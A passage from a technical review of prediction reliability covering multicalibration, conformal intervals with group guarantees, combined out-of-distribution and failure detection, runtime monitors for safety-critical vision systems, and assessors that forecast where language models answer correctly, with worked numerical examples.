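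*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports results for a task about laptop computers in American census data. Isotonic regression lowered one measure of miscalibration across groups from 0.047 to 0.032. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, raised it to 0.41 and also made overall calibration much worse, so the curve evidently did not suit these scores. Another measure hardly changed with isotonic regression (0.459 before and 0.460 after), so the apparent benefit depends on the measure used.

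The amount of data needed is another obstacle. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a result that, for a finite family, the number of cases needed grows roughly with 1/γ³, where γ is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about eight times as much data. It also proves that measuring a given model's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated model, so an outside auditor may have a harder task than the developer.

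### Intervals with guarantees for chosen groups

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, do something comparable for prediction intervals. Instead of 90% coverage at every input, they require

E[h(X) · (1[Y in the interval] − 0.9)] = 0

for every function h in a family that the user chooses. If h is 1 for women and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that coverage among women is 90%. A function can also give cases different weights. If h is 2 for people over 70 and 1 for others, the condition means 90% coverage in a population where older people count double. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this as a partial way round the impossibility result. If the family contained every possible function, the condition would again demand coverage at every input.

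The method fits the width of the intervals to the calibration errors by quantile regression. For 90% coverage, the regression penalizes each unit by which an error exceeds the margin nine times as heavily as each unit by which the margin exceeds an error. Suppose the margin is 3 units, plus 1 for women and 2 for people over 70, so a woman over 70 gets ±6. At the best fit, slightly widening the intervals for women cannot reduce the total penalty. Nine women's outcomes must therefore fall inside their intervals for each one that falls outside, which is 90% coverage. The same holds for people over 70, even though the groups overlap. The method includes the new case in the fit by trying possible outcomes for it, so the guarantee does not require a very large sample.

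### Groups outside the family and shifted data

All these guarantees concern averages over the chosen groups, so a weak group can hide where two of them intersect. Suppose a model again predicts a 30% risk for four groups of 100 patients, but the observed deaths are as follows:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 50% | 10% |
| Under 70 | 10% | 50% |

Women, men, older patients and younger patients each have a death rate of exactly 30%. If the family contains only these groups, the multicalibration loop makes no corrections, even though every prediction is 20 percentage points off for patients of that sex and age. Conformal intervals with separate terms for sex and age can hide undercoverage in the same way.

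Adding all the intersections to the family quickly leaves some groups with too few cases to certify. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if each attribute can be "yes", "no" or "either". To certify an error rate below 5% in all of them, an auditor would need 273 error-free cases in each. With 100,000 held-out cases, a group defined by a "yes" or "no" on all ten attributes would contain 98 on average.

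A change in the mix of patients within a group can also invalidate a certificate. Suppose that among patients over 70, a model is wrong on 3% of routine cases and 20% of complicated ones. If 90% of the cases are routine, the error rate is 4.7% and the group could pass a 5% limit. At a specialist hospital where half the cases are complicated, the same model would have an error rate of 11.5% on patients over 70.

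Cherian and Candès extend their audit to some changes of this kind by reweighting the held-out cases. For an artificial population concentrated in three separate stretches of the input range, they used 1,000 cases to show that a 90% interval still had at least 84.0% coverage. With 90% confidence, the bounds hold simultaneously for every smooth reweighting in a large family.

Reweighting requires held-out cases that resemble the new population. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces unfamiliar images, no weighting of the old images can represent them. Reweighting by inputs also cannot account for a new treatment that changes the outcomes of patients whose records look the same as before. An OOD detector might flag the unfamiliar images, but the hospital would need new outcomes to detect the treatment's effect.

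## Combining the search for in-distribution errors with out-of-distribution detection

A hospital that adds a new scanner will still receive ordinary images from the old one. For each image, it has to decide whether the image resembles the training data and, if so, whether to rely on the model's prediction. Out-of-distribution detection addresses the first question, and failure detection addresses the second by scoring predictions so that correct ones rank above incorrect ones. Either score can be used for selective prediction, in which a system uses a prediction only if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or another method.

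Researchers have usually tested the two kinds of score separately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested them together. Their system gives every input an OOD score s_OOD, which is higher for familiar inputs, and a confidence score s_ID. It accepts a prediction only if

s_OOD ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID ≥ τ_ID

where τ_OOD and τ_ID are thresholds. The OOD images in their tests show things outside the model's classes, so every accepted OOD image counts as a failure, just like an accepted ID error.

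### Measuring both decisions at once

Suppose a system accepts A predictions, T of them right, in a test with N in-distribution inputs. Its precision is T/A and its recall is T/N. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2T / (A + N)

Li and colleagues report the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves and call it DS-F1, for "double scoring". The table applies the formula to an invented test with 1,000 ID inputs, of which the model gets 100 wrong, and 200 OOD inputs:

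| What decides | Right, accepted | ID errors accepted | OOD accepted | Failures among accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accept all) | 900 | 100 | 200 | 25.0% | 0.818 |
| OOD detector alone | 870 | 80 | 40 | 12.1% | 0.874 |
| OOD detector and confidence score | 840 | 20 | 30 | 5.6% | 0.889 |
| Perfect OOD detector | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% | 0.900 |
| Perfect error monitor | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.947 |

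Adding the confidence score removes 60 ID errors and 10 OOD inputs, but also 30 right predictions. This more than halves the share of failures and raises F1 from 0.874 to 0.889. The perfect OOD detector has an even higher F1 because it keeps all 900 right predictions, although it accepts every ID error and its share of failures is almost twice that of the combined method.

By the formula, rejecting a group of predictions raises F1 only if the share of correct ones among them is below half the current F1. The confidence score raised F1 because only 30% of the predictions it rejected were correct, which is below half of 0.874, or 0.437. A cautious user would also want to reject predictions that are correct much more often than that. In the opening example of 10,000 cases, rejecting the weak tenth, on which the model was right 60% of the time, raises accuracy but lowers F1 from 0.942 to 0.928.

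The second measure, DS-AURC, takes in all levels of caution. The risk of a set of accepted predictions is the share of failures in it:

risk = (accepted ID errors + accepted OOD inputs) / A

Li and colleagues find the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds allows for each share of ID inputs a system might accept, from none to all. DS-AURC is the average of these risks, so lower is better. The ordinary AURC does the same with one score and one threshold.

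### Results for near and far OOD images

The tests follow OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection. Its near-OOD images resemble the training images but show other classes, while its far-OOD images look quite different. One set of tests used a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.3%. The near-OOD images were other small photographs, and the far-OOD images included handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

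The researchers paired one confidence score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with many OOD scores, including KNN, Gram and ViM. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in the network's embedding. Gram compares statistics from all layers of the network with those of the training images. ViM combines the network's output with its embedding.

| Scores used | F1, near | F1, far | Average risk, near | Average risk, far |
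|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.674 | 0.570 | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| MSP and KNN | 0.677 | 0.583 | 19.7% | 33.5% |
| MSP and ViM | 0.675 | 0.589 | 19.8% | 32.1% |
| MSP and Gram | 0.674 | 0.592 | 20.1% | 31.3% |

A second score hardly helped with near-OOD images. It helped more with far-OOD images, where Gram cut the average risk by 5.5 percentage points. The pattern was the same for a larger network trained on ImageNet, whose F1 rose by at most 0.0015 for near-OOD images and 0.0055 for far-OOD images.

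Li and colleagues compare each pair with the OOD score alone, which makes the gains look larger. Gram had the lowest far-OOD F1 of all the scores when used alone, 0.461, yet it gave the best result when paired with MSP, 0.592. MSP alone scored 0.570, so adding Gram raised F1 by only 0.022.

The far-OOD results on CIFAR-100 are worse than the near-OOD results, although far-OOD images should be easier to recognise. MSP separated ID from OOD images about equally well in both tests, with an AUC of 0.81 for near and 0.79 for far, so the far-OOD results are probably worse only because the far sets contain more images. Both measures depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images. If the invented test had 2,000 OOD inputs instead of 200 and the system accepted the same proportions, F1 would fall from 0.874 to 0.740 with the detector alone and from 0.889 to 0.778 with both scores. A hospital that doesn't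 know how many unfamiliar images to expect therefore can't estimate its own risk from a benchmark.

For near-OOD images, better training improved results more than adding any second score. Li and colleagues propose SURE+, a training recipe that combines heavily altered training images with a more stable way of fitting the parameters. With MSP alone, it raised near-OOD F1 from 0.674 to 0.707. Much of this gain may reflect higher accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%. A wrong prediction on an ID input lowers recall even if the system rejects it, so even a perfect error monitor's F1 would rise from 0.872 to 0.899.

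### Two classifiers whose ranking depends on the measure

Li and colleagues use two CIFAR-100 classifiers to explain why separate tests can leave a developer undecided. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The CutMix classifier was better at telling CIFAR-100 photographs from handwritten digits, but worse at ranking its own ID predictions. Its average risk on ID images alone was 6.9%, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary classifier, though this gap could be chance because the CutMix figure varied by about 0.7 points between runs. It is also unclear from the paper which classifier is more accurate. The text describes the CutMix classifier as slightly more accurate, which matches the reported averages of 77.8% for CutMix and 77.3% for the ordinary classifier, but a caption says that the ordinary classifier does better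 on both ID measures.

The joint measures favour the ordinary classifier in this example, which uses an OOD score called KLM. Averages over all the far-OOD sets show that the choice of OOD score can reverse the order:

| OOD score paired with MSP | F1, ordinary | F1, CutMix | Average risk, ordinary | Average risk, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLM | 0.571 | 0.559 | 35.1% | 39.1% |
| OpenMax | 0.571 | 0.608 | 36.6% | 35.0% |
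| KNN | 0.583 | 0.598 | 33.5% | 31.2% |

A joint measure therefore ranks complete systems, each with a classifier and two scores, and does not show which classifier is more reliable in general. But it reveals trade-offs that a test of one task would miss. SURE, the predecessor of SURE+, lowered the average risk on ID images from 6.2% to 4.5%, but its far-OOD F1 with MSP was 0.531, below the 0.570 of ordinary training.

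### Whether a second score can do harm

Li and colleagues claim that using two scores is never worse than using one. They prove this by treating a system with one score as a system with two scores whose second threshold is so low that it rejects nothing. The best pair of thresholds therefore cannot be worse than the best single threshold.

This would hold even if the second score were a random number, because the search could always ignore it. It also requires choosing the thresholds on the evaluation data, using the correct answers. Yet in some of the paper's results, adding a score lowers F1. With ViM as the OOD score and another detector, ReAct, as the confidence score, near-OOD F1 was 0.599, although ReAct alone reached 0.663. The search must have missed some of the better thresholds, because a poor score can't lower the best F1 if the search can ignore it. Li and colleagues instead take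 such results as a sign that OOD scores make poor confidence scores.

A deployed system has to fix its thresholds in advance. Li and colleagues tested this once, with MSP and ReAct. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with near-OOD photographs, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits:

| Scores used | F1, validation | F1, test, thresholds from validation | F1, test, thresholds chosen on the test data |
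|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| ReAct | 0.317 | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.332 | 0.260 | 0.319 |

Two scores still did better than one, by 0.011. But with thresholds chosen on the validation data, the two scores together did worse than either score alone with its ideal threshold, so in this test choosing a threshold well helped more than adding a second score. The ideal MSP threshold fell from 0.927 on the validation data to 0.371 on the test data. ReAct may have recognised the digits so well that a strict confidence threshold mainly discarded good predictions.

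The 0.011 might not hold on other data. Suppose that in the invented test a confidence threshold fixed beforehand is too strict and rejects 60 right predictions, 20 ID errors and 10 OOD inputs, leaving 810 right predictions, 60 ID errors and 30 OOD inputs. F1 would fall from 0.874 to 0.853, but failures would also fall, from 12.1% to 10.0% of accepted inputs. Whether the second score did harm then depends on how much worse it is to accept a failure than to reject a right prediction.

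### The dispute over what an OOD detector is for

The joint evaluation addresses a criticism in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), which points out that four separate research fields worked on detecting failures, each with its own measures and baselines. Researchers typically expected failures on inputs that differ from the training data, and often considered only shifts that change the label, such as new classes. The paper argues that assuming label-preserving shifts, such as a change in lighting, cause no failures is unrealistic for most applications.

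Guérin and colleagues reject OOD detection as the framework for stopping errors. They instead judge monitors by the errors they catch, and call this out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* notes that this avoids arguments about what counts as OOD. The change also affects how to build a monitor. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified examples from the data used to fit monitors, the monitors improved.

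Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, describe the practical difficulty with a self-driving car. Its camera may show familiar objects in heavy snow, where the system should keep its right predictions and reject the wrong ones. It may also show a sheep, which the system never learned to recognise and should always reject. Training a network to reject one kind of failure can make it worse at rejecting another. Zhu and Zhang therefore train a small add-on for each kind and combine them as

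(1 − α) × add-on for changed conditions + α × add-on for new classes

A user can then shift the balance by changing α without retraining the whole network.

A defender of OOD detection can reply that a model should refuse an unfamiliar input even when its guess is right, because nobody could have known it was right, as with the lucky guess about q3 in Shahbazi and Asudeh's example. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) take the related view that a good detector should separate OOD inputs equally well from ID inputs the model gets right and from those it gets wrong, so that its score reflects the shift and not just the correctness of predictions.

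The dispute matters little for new classes, because no available answer is right and both sides would refuse. It matters for known classes under changed conditions. Refusing every brightened photograph in Guérin and colleagues' test would have discarded mostly correct predictions, but they could know this only because they had tested the network on labelled brightened photographs. Refusal is the safer default until a developer has run such a test. After that, the measured error rate is a better basis for deciding whether to refuse than the fact that the images are unusual.

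### What OOD scores reveal about errors

Krumpl and colleagues measured how far OOD scores respond to errors at all. They took 56 networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50), all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and ran 21 detectors on each. The table gives the average AUC of three detectors on three tasks:

| Score | Right from wrong ID predictions | OOD from right ID predictions | OOD from wrong ID predictions |
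|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Gram | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Gram does no better than guessing at finding ID errors, so a system that relied on it alone would accept them as often as correct predictions. This also suggests why Gram worked so well with MSP in the other study, since it adds information that MSP lacks. MSP often fails to distinguish ID errors from OOD inputs. This matters little in a system that only accepts or refuses, because it should refuse both, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to know whether to collect new kinds of data or improve the model on the existing kinds.

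A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily support better OOD detection. Among networks less accurate than the standard one (76.2%), average OOD detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks, there was almost no relation (−0.08). The researchers describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but the fall is slight on average and differs greatly between detectors. They link the fall to training methods such as CutMix, which compress the network's embeddings and make ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

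The match between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUC, more than either factor alone. A developer should therefore choose an OOD detector after training the model and test the two together. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and Gram, because their performance varied less.

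### Errors made with high confidence

Confidence scores miss errors that the model makes confidently, so a system that automatically accepts confident predictions will pass those errors on without warning. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) attribute part of this problem to how much information maximum softmax probability (MSP) discards. One of their networks, ViT-B/16, represents each image with 768 numbers. At any given image, small changes to these numbers affect MSP along only one direction in the 768-dimensional space.

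OOD detectors use more of the embedding, but they are poor substitutes. On altered images of known classes, MSP separated ViT-B/16's right predictions from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.85. KNN scored 0.49 and Mahalanobis distance 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Shin and Kim found that most of what such detectors know about the classes is already contained in MSP. Their method, CANARY, keeps the part that is not:

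1. Take the embeddings of the training images that the model classified correctly. Use PCA to find their 512 main directions, and remove these from every embedding. What is left is the residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Compare this distance and the MSP with those of correctly classified validation images. This turns them into two values between 0 and 1, s_r and s_m, which are low when the distance is unusually large or the confidence unusually low.
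4. Combine them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with a weight w chosen on ordinary ID images.

Suppose one image has a fairly high confidence (s_m = 0.6) but is very unusual for its predicted class (s_r = 0.01), and another has a lower confidence (s_m = 0.2) but is typical (s_r = 0.5). With w = 0.7, their scores are −1.74 and −1.33, so the more confident image is ranked as less trustworthy. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.72 and −1.56, and the order reverses. Shin and Kim's weights ranged from 0.70 for the network with the weakest MSP to 0.95 for those with the strongest.

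Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on 77 sets of altered or unusual ImageNet images. CANARY's AUC matched or beat MSP's in 379 of the 385 cases and was at most 0.0002 lower in the rest. This is better evidence than Li and colleagues' guarantee, because Shin and Kim fixed the weight beforehand and their result could have turned out otherwise. However, 375 of the cases are artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, so the cases are far from independent.

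The gains are also small. Average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weakest. Since AUC covers errors at every level of confidence, these figures don't measure how many of the most confident errors CANARY catches. CANARY cannot catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because neither of its parts flags it.

### Sorting uncertain inputs by cause

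A refusal is more useful if it comes with a reason. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, sort the inputs that an uncertainty method has flagged into three types. Seedat and colleagues had only checked how often Data-SUITE's flags coincided with those of OOD detectors. The sorting uses the model's embedding and a labelled validation set:

1. Calculate the density of training examples around the flagged input. If it is lower than at the most isolated training example, the input is OOD.
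2. Otherwise, divide the validation examples by true class and predicted class. For each combination, calculate the density around the input. This gives a table P, the confusion density matrix, in which P(c, k) refers to examples of class c that the model assigned to class k.
3. If the model predicts class k for the input, add up P(c, c) over all other classes c. A high sum means that correctly classified examples of other classes lie close by, so the input is a boundary case.
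4. Add up P(c, k) over the same classes. A high sum means that the model has wrongly predicted k for similar examples, so the input is ID-misclassified.

An input can be both a boundary case and ID-misclassified, or neither. Each type suggests a different repair. OOD inputs call for new kinds of labelled data. Adjusting the existing model may be enough for boundary cases. ID-misclassified inputs that are not near a boundary are harder to handle, and may need a different embedding or training set.

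The last type comes close to a map of weak regions built from validation errors. But its score is not an error rate. Suppose the model predicts "dog" for a new photograph, and take the density to be the share of each group that lies nearby:

| Validation examples | Number | Nearby | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs predicted as dogs | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Cats predicted as cats | 800 | 8 | 0.01 |
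| Cats predicted as dogs | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The ID-misclassified score is 0.50, far above the boundary score of 0.01. Yet of the 42 nearby photographs that the model called dogs, only two were cats, an error rate of 4.8%. The score is high because half of all such errors occur in this region, regardless of how rare they are. To know how often the model is right here, a user also has to count its correct predictions.

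ID errors are the hardest type to identify. In a test on an altered version of CIFAR-10, the F1 score was 0.97 for OOD images, 0.89 for boundary images and 0.71 for ID errors. The 0.97 is for an easy task, because the OOD images were handwritten digits among colour photographs.

### Using a score and a map together

A score assigns each input its own number, without dividing the data into regions. It ranks predictions, but how often the model is right at a given score has to be measured separately. A map includes the measured accuracy for each region but treats all inputs within a region alike. A score can therefore help separate good predictions from bad ones within a region, and a map can show where the score is misleading.

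Suppose a system accepts every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.9. On held-out cases, it accepts 800 predictions in region A, of which 784 are right (98%), and 100 in region B, of which 80 are right (80%). Overall accuracy is 96%, so a developer who checks only that figure would miss the weakness in B. If the developer raises the threshold in B to 0.97, and the system then accepts 50 predictions there, of which 48 are right, accuracy rises to 96% in B and 97.9% overall. However, the system now rejects 32 right predictions that it previously accepted.

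A map can also catch errors that CANARY misses. A collapsed lung without a chest drain may resemble a typical normal lung in the network's features, so the network can be both confident and wrong. A developer who has tested films without drains separately knows that the network misses more collapses in them, whatever its confidence. To apply this to a new patient, the system must detect whether the film shows a drain. It could not use regions that depend on the true diagnosis, as Domino's clusters do, because a new patient's diagnosis is not yet known.

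A deployed system could combine the checks as follows:

1. Check whether the input resembles the data on which the developer tested the model. If it doesn't, refuse and record it as unfamiliar.
2. Find the input's region. If the measured error rate there is too high, or there were too few cases to measure it, refuse and record the region.
3. Compare the confidence score with the threshold for that region.
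4. Have people label a random sample of accepted and refused cases, and use them to update the regions and thresholds.

Every check also rejects some correct predictions, so the developer has to test the whole sequence on cases that weren't used to set it up. The separate thresholds in step 3 require enough labelled cases from each region, which limits how finely the developer can divide the map, much as it limits certificates for many groups.

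Aviation has begun to specify monitors in a similar way. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes monitoring of a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check on the internal representation that would discard a prediction if the network's features lack the content on which its estimates normally rely. An image can still look valid and produce a confident estimate when that content is missing. The paper calls such inputs out-of-model-scope, although Guérin and colleagues use that name for inputs on which the prediction is wrong. The two definitions differ because a network can be right by luck when the expected features are missing and wrong when they are present. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical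 Machine Learning* (2026), also about landing, uses Guérin and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, developers can still use many existing OOD detectors, but they have to judge them by how well they anticipate the errors of the model in use.

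## Predicting where a language model will answer correctly

A hospital can compare a new X-ray with those in its model's training set, but the user of a language model usually can't make that comparison, because the training text is enormous and the developers of many leading models don't publish it. Even someone with the full text would struggle to say whether a question is in-distribution. A question about an obscure tax law may be worded in a new way even though the law appears in hundreds of training documents. Or the law may be missing from the training text, even though the text contains thousands of similar questions about other laws.

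DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that a user can't predict from this figure whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one that is plainly very easy or very hard. In the supplement to the version that *Nature* published, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add that a test set can represent the future inputs of a model built for one task, but no fixed set of questions can represent everything people ask a general-purpose model.

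One approach is to train an assessor, a second program that reads a question and predicts whether the language model will answer it correctly. Unlike a confidence score taken from the model's output, an assessor's prediction can be used to reject a question before the model runs. Researchers who test assessors use "in-distribution" more narrowly, to mean questions from the same sources as the assessor's training questions. A question can therefore be out-of-distribution for the assessor but well represented in the language model's training data, or the reverse.

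### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues describe every question by how much it demands of whoever answers it. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high, including anything beyond):

| Group | Scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking skills | 11 | logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, working out what other people believe |
| Knowledge | 5 | natural sciences, applied sciences such as medicine and law, everyday facts |
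| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | atypicality, volume |

A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The levels are judgments guided by written descriptions and three example questions per level, not survey results.

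Atypicality comes closest to measuring whether a question is in-distribution for the language model. A rater scores how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests, since a model may answer a common question from memory without having the skill the question is meant to test. But the rater sees only the question and the scale, not any model's training text, so the rating is a guess about text in general and is the same for every model.

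Volume measures the length of a task and rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete it. Ten simple additions require no more mathematical skill than one, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each addition right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A map based on skill alone would put the single addition and the set of ten in the same region.

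GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, or published test collections. For each scale, it received the scale's description and the question, reasoned step by step and ended with a whole number from 0 to 5. It produced 289,944 ratings in total. Rating 50 questions on one scale by hand usually took 30 to 60 minutes, so people would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

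To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, with three people rating each one. They discussed large disagreements and settled on a level. On an agreement index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is generally considered good, agreement among the three human raters averaged 0.83 before discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with the settled levels averaged 0.86. Agreement was lowest on the scale for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75. This shows that GPT-4o applies the descriptions much as their authors do, though outsiders might read them differently.

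The questions are also cleaner than those people ask in practice. The researchers chose tasks with answers that a program could check, then removed questions that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, and those on which two automatic graders disagreed. This removed about 27% of the original 21,996 questions.

### Fitting an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the 16,108 questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they proceed as follows:

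1. At each level of the scale, keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the shares. Give every level the same weight, unless it has fewer than 100 questions.
4. Read off the level at which the curve passes 50%. This is the ability.

If a is the ability and k the steepness of the curve, the chance of success at level l is

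P(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a)))

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on natural sciences. This figure is based on about 3,785 questions, of which the model answered 62% correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower that average below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be unchanged. Ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, unlike scores from most statistical methods borrowed from human testing.

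One of the rated questions is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. The table gives its five highest demands next to the abilities of an invented model:

| Scale | Demand | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 5 | 4.2 |
| Natural sciences | 4 | 4.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.6 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 4.1 |

The model's ability is below the question's demand only on applied sciences. If k is 1, the curve for that scale gives the model a 31% chance of success at level 5. That curve already describes questions whose other demands are no higher than 5, so the other demands don't need separate curves. If a doctor lowered the applied science demand to 2 by adding the formula and an explanation of it to the prompt, natural sciences would become the highest demand, at level 4, and the chance of success would rise to 57%.

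Zhou and colleagues describe such explanations as causal. Their data alone cannot establish causation, because questions that are demanding in one way tend to be demanding in others. The same medical question is at level 5 on one kind of knowledge and level 4 on another, so a failure could come from either. Adding the formula and asking the question again would test the explanation directly.

### Half right is not reliable

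An ability of 4.3 means that the model fails on half of the questions at that level. A user who wants a reliable region needs a higher standard, and where the model meets it depends on the steepness of the curve. The table shows the highest level at which a model with an ability of 4.3 reaches each success rate:

| Success rate | Steepness 1 | Steepness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
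| 95% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 99% | none | 2.0 |

The two models have the same ability, but the first reaches 95% only on questions of very low demand. It never reaches 99%, since its curve starts at 98.7% at level 0. In the actual results, the curves for attention were steep and similar across models, while those for knowledge of social sciences were flatter, a difference that a profile listing only abilities does not show.

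Microsoft's project summary, *ADeLe*, states that AI systems can reason "only up to a point" and that the method identifies this point for each model. At that point the model is as likely to fail as to succeed, and errors begin well before it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 *Nature* study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, for the finding that success on difficult questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, even in the same subject. Zhou and colleagues' later curves allow for this, since a curve need not start at 100% success at level 0, and for early models it often starts much lower.

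To avoid negative values, the researchers report a model's ability as the area under its curve from level 0 upwards. This area nearly equals the 50% point, the level at which the model is right half the time, when the curve starts close to 100%. For weak models, the area can exceed the 50% point. If a model succeeds 62% of the time at level 0 and 50% at level 1, for example, the area is about 1.95, almost twice the 50% point of 1.

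The limits of the strongest models are harder to measure. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of all the questions, and the collection contains few that are too hard for it. Some abilities are above 5, where there are no data to fit the curve. The researchers constrain the curve there by assuming that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and this assumption has half of the total weight in the fit. The newest of the 15 models date from around the turn of 2025. Microsoft's summary mentions gains for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, but measuring the limits of models stronger than o1 well would require harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second scale from 5 to 10 for questions already rated 5.

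### From demands to a forecast

A profile can give a rough forecast, but Zhou and colleagues get better forecasts by training a separate assessor for each language model. The assessor is a random forest that takes a question's 18 demands and its unguessability and outputs the probability of a correct answer. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings of the question, and with an 8-billion-parameter language model that they trained to predict success from the question's text.

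They first tested all three on held-out questions from the familiar tasks, then left out whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. The table gives each assessor's AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones and, in brackets, its calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probability and the observed success rate. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

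| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Trained language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than the trained language model does, although they give more accurate probabilities. They have an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings do no better than guessing. The embeddings probably fail there because words identify a question's source, which is useless or misleading when the source is new. The ratings probably still work because a demand for level 4 logic means roughly the same thing in a law exam and a puzzle book.

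Forecasts got worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame the collection of questions, which has too few very hard ones and lacks many combinations of demands.

In the 2025 preprint, the method predicts GPT-4o's performance with an AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but the preprint's 0.88 is for familiar tasks, and an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts are right. GPT-4o may also be unusually easy to predict because it rated the questions itself and the researchers used its answers to decide which questions were too hard to grade. This effect is probably small, since the AUC for Llama-3.1-405B, which had neither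 advantage, was 0.87 on familiar tasks.

A more serious problem is that an assessor can get a high AUC by telling easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't tell which questions within a task the model will answer correctly. Suppose half of the questions come from a task on which the model is right 95% of the time and half from one on which it is right 45% of the time. An assessor that gives every question its task's average would have an AUC of 0.80. Zhou and colleagues compare their assessor with the model's average over all questions, which has an AUC of 0.5 by definition. Each task's average would be a harder baseline to beat on familiar tasks.

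Task labels are part of the problem. The researchers found from their demand ratings that many benchmarks tested skills other than those their names suggested. A set of civil service questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most other scales. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. A region such as "reasoning questions" is therefore too broad to trust or reject as a whole, and demand ratings offer a way to divide it.

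The random forest trains in about four seconds on a laptop, but the assessor needs 18 ratings from GPT-4o for each new question. For a short question, these ratings could cost more than asking the language model and checking its answer. The researchers found that 6 of the scales predict success nearly as well as all of them, so using only those 6 would reduce the cost. They also found that 6,179 of the questions produce almost the same ability profiles as the full set. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets for language models.

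### How much of a test is predictable

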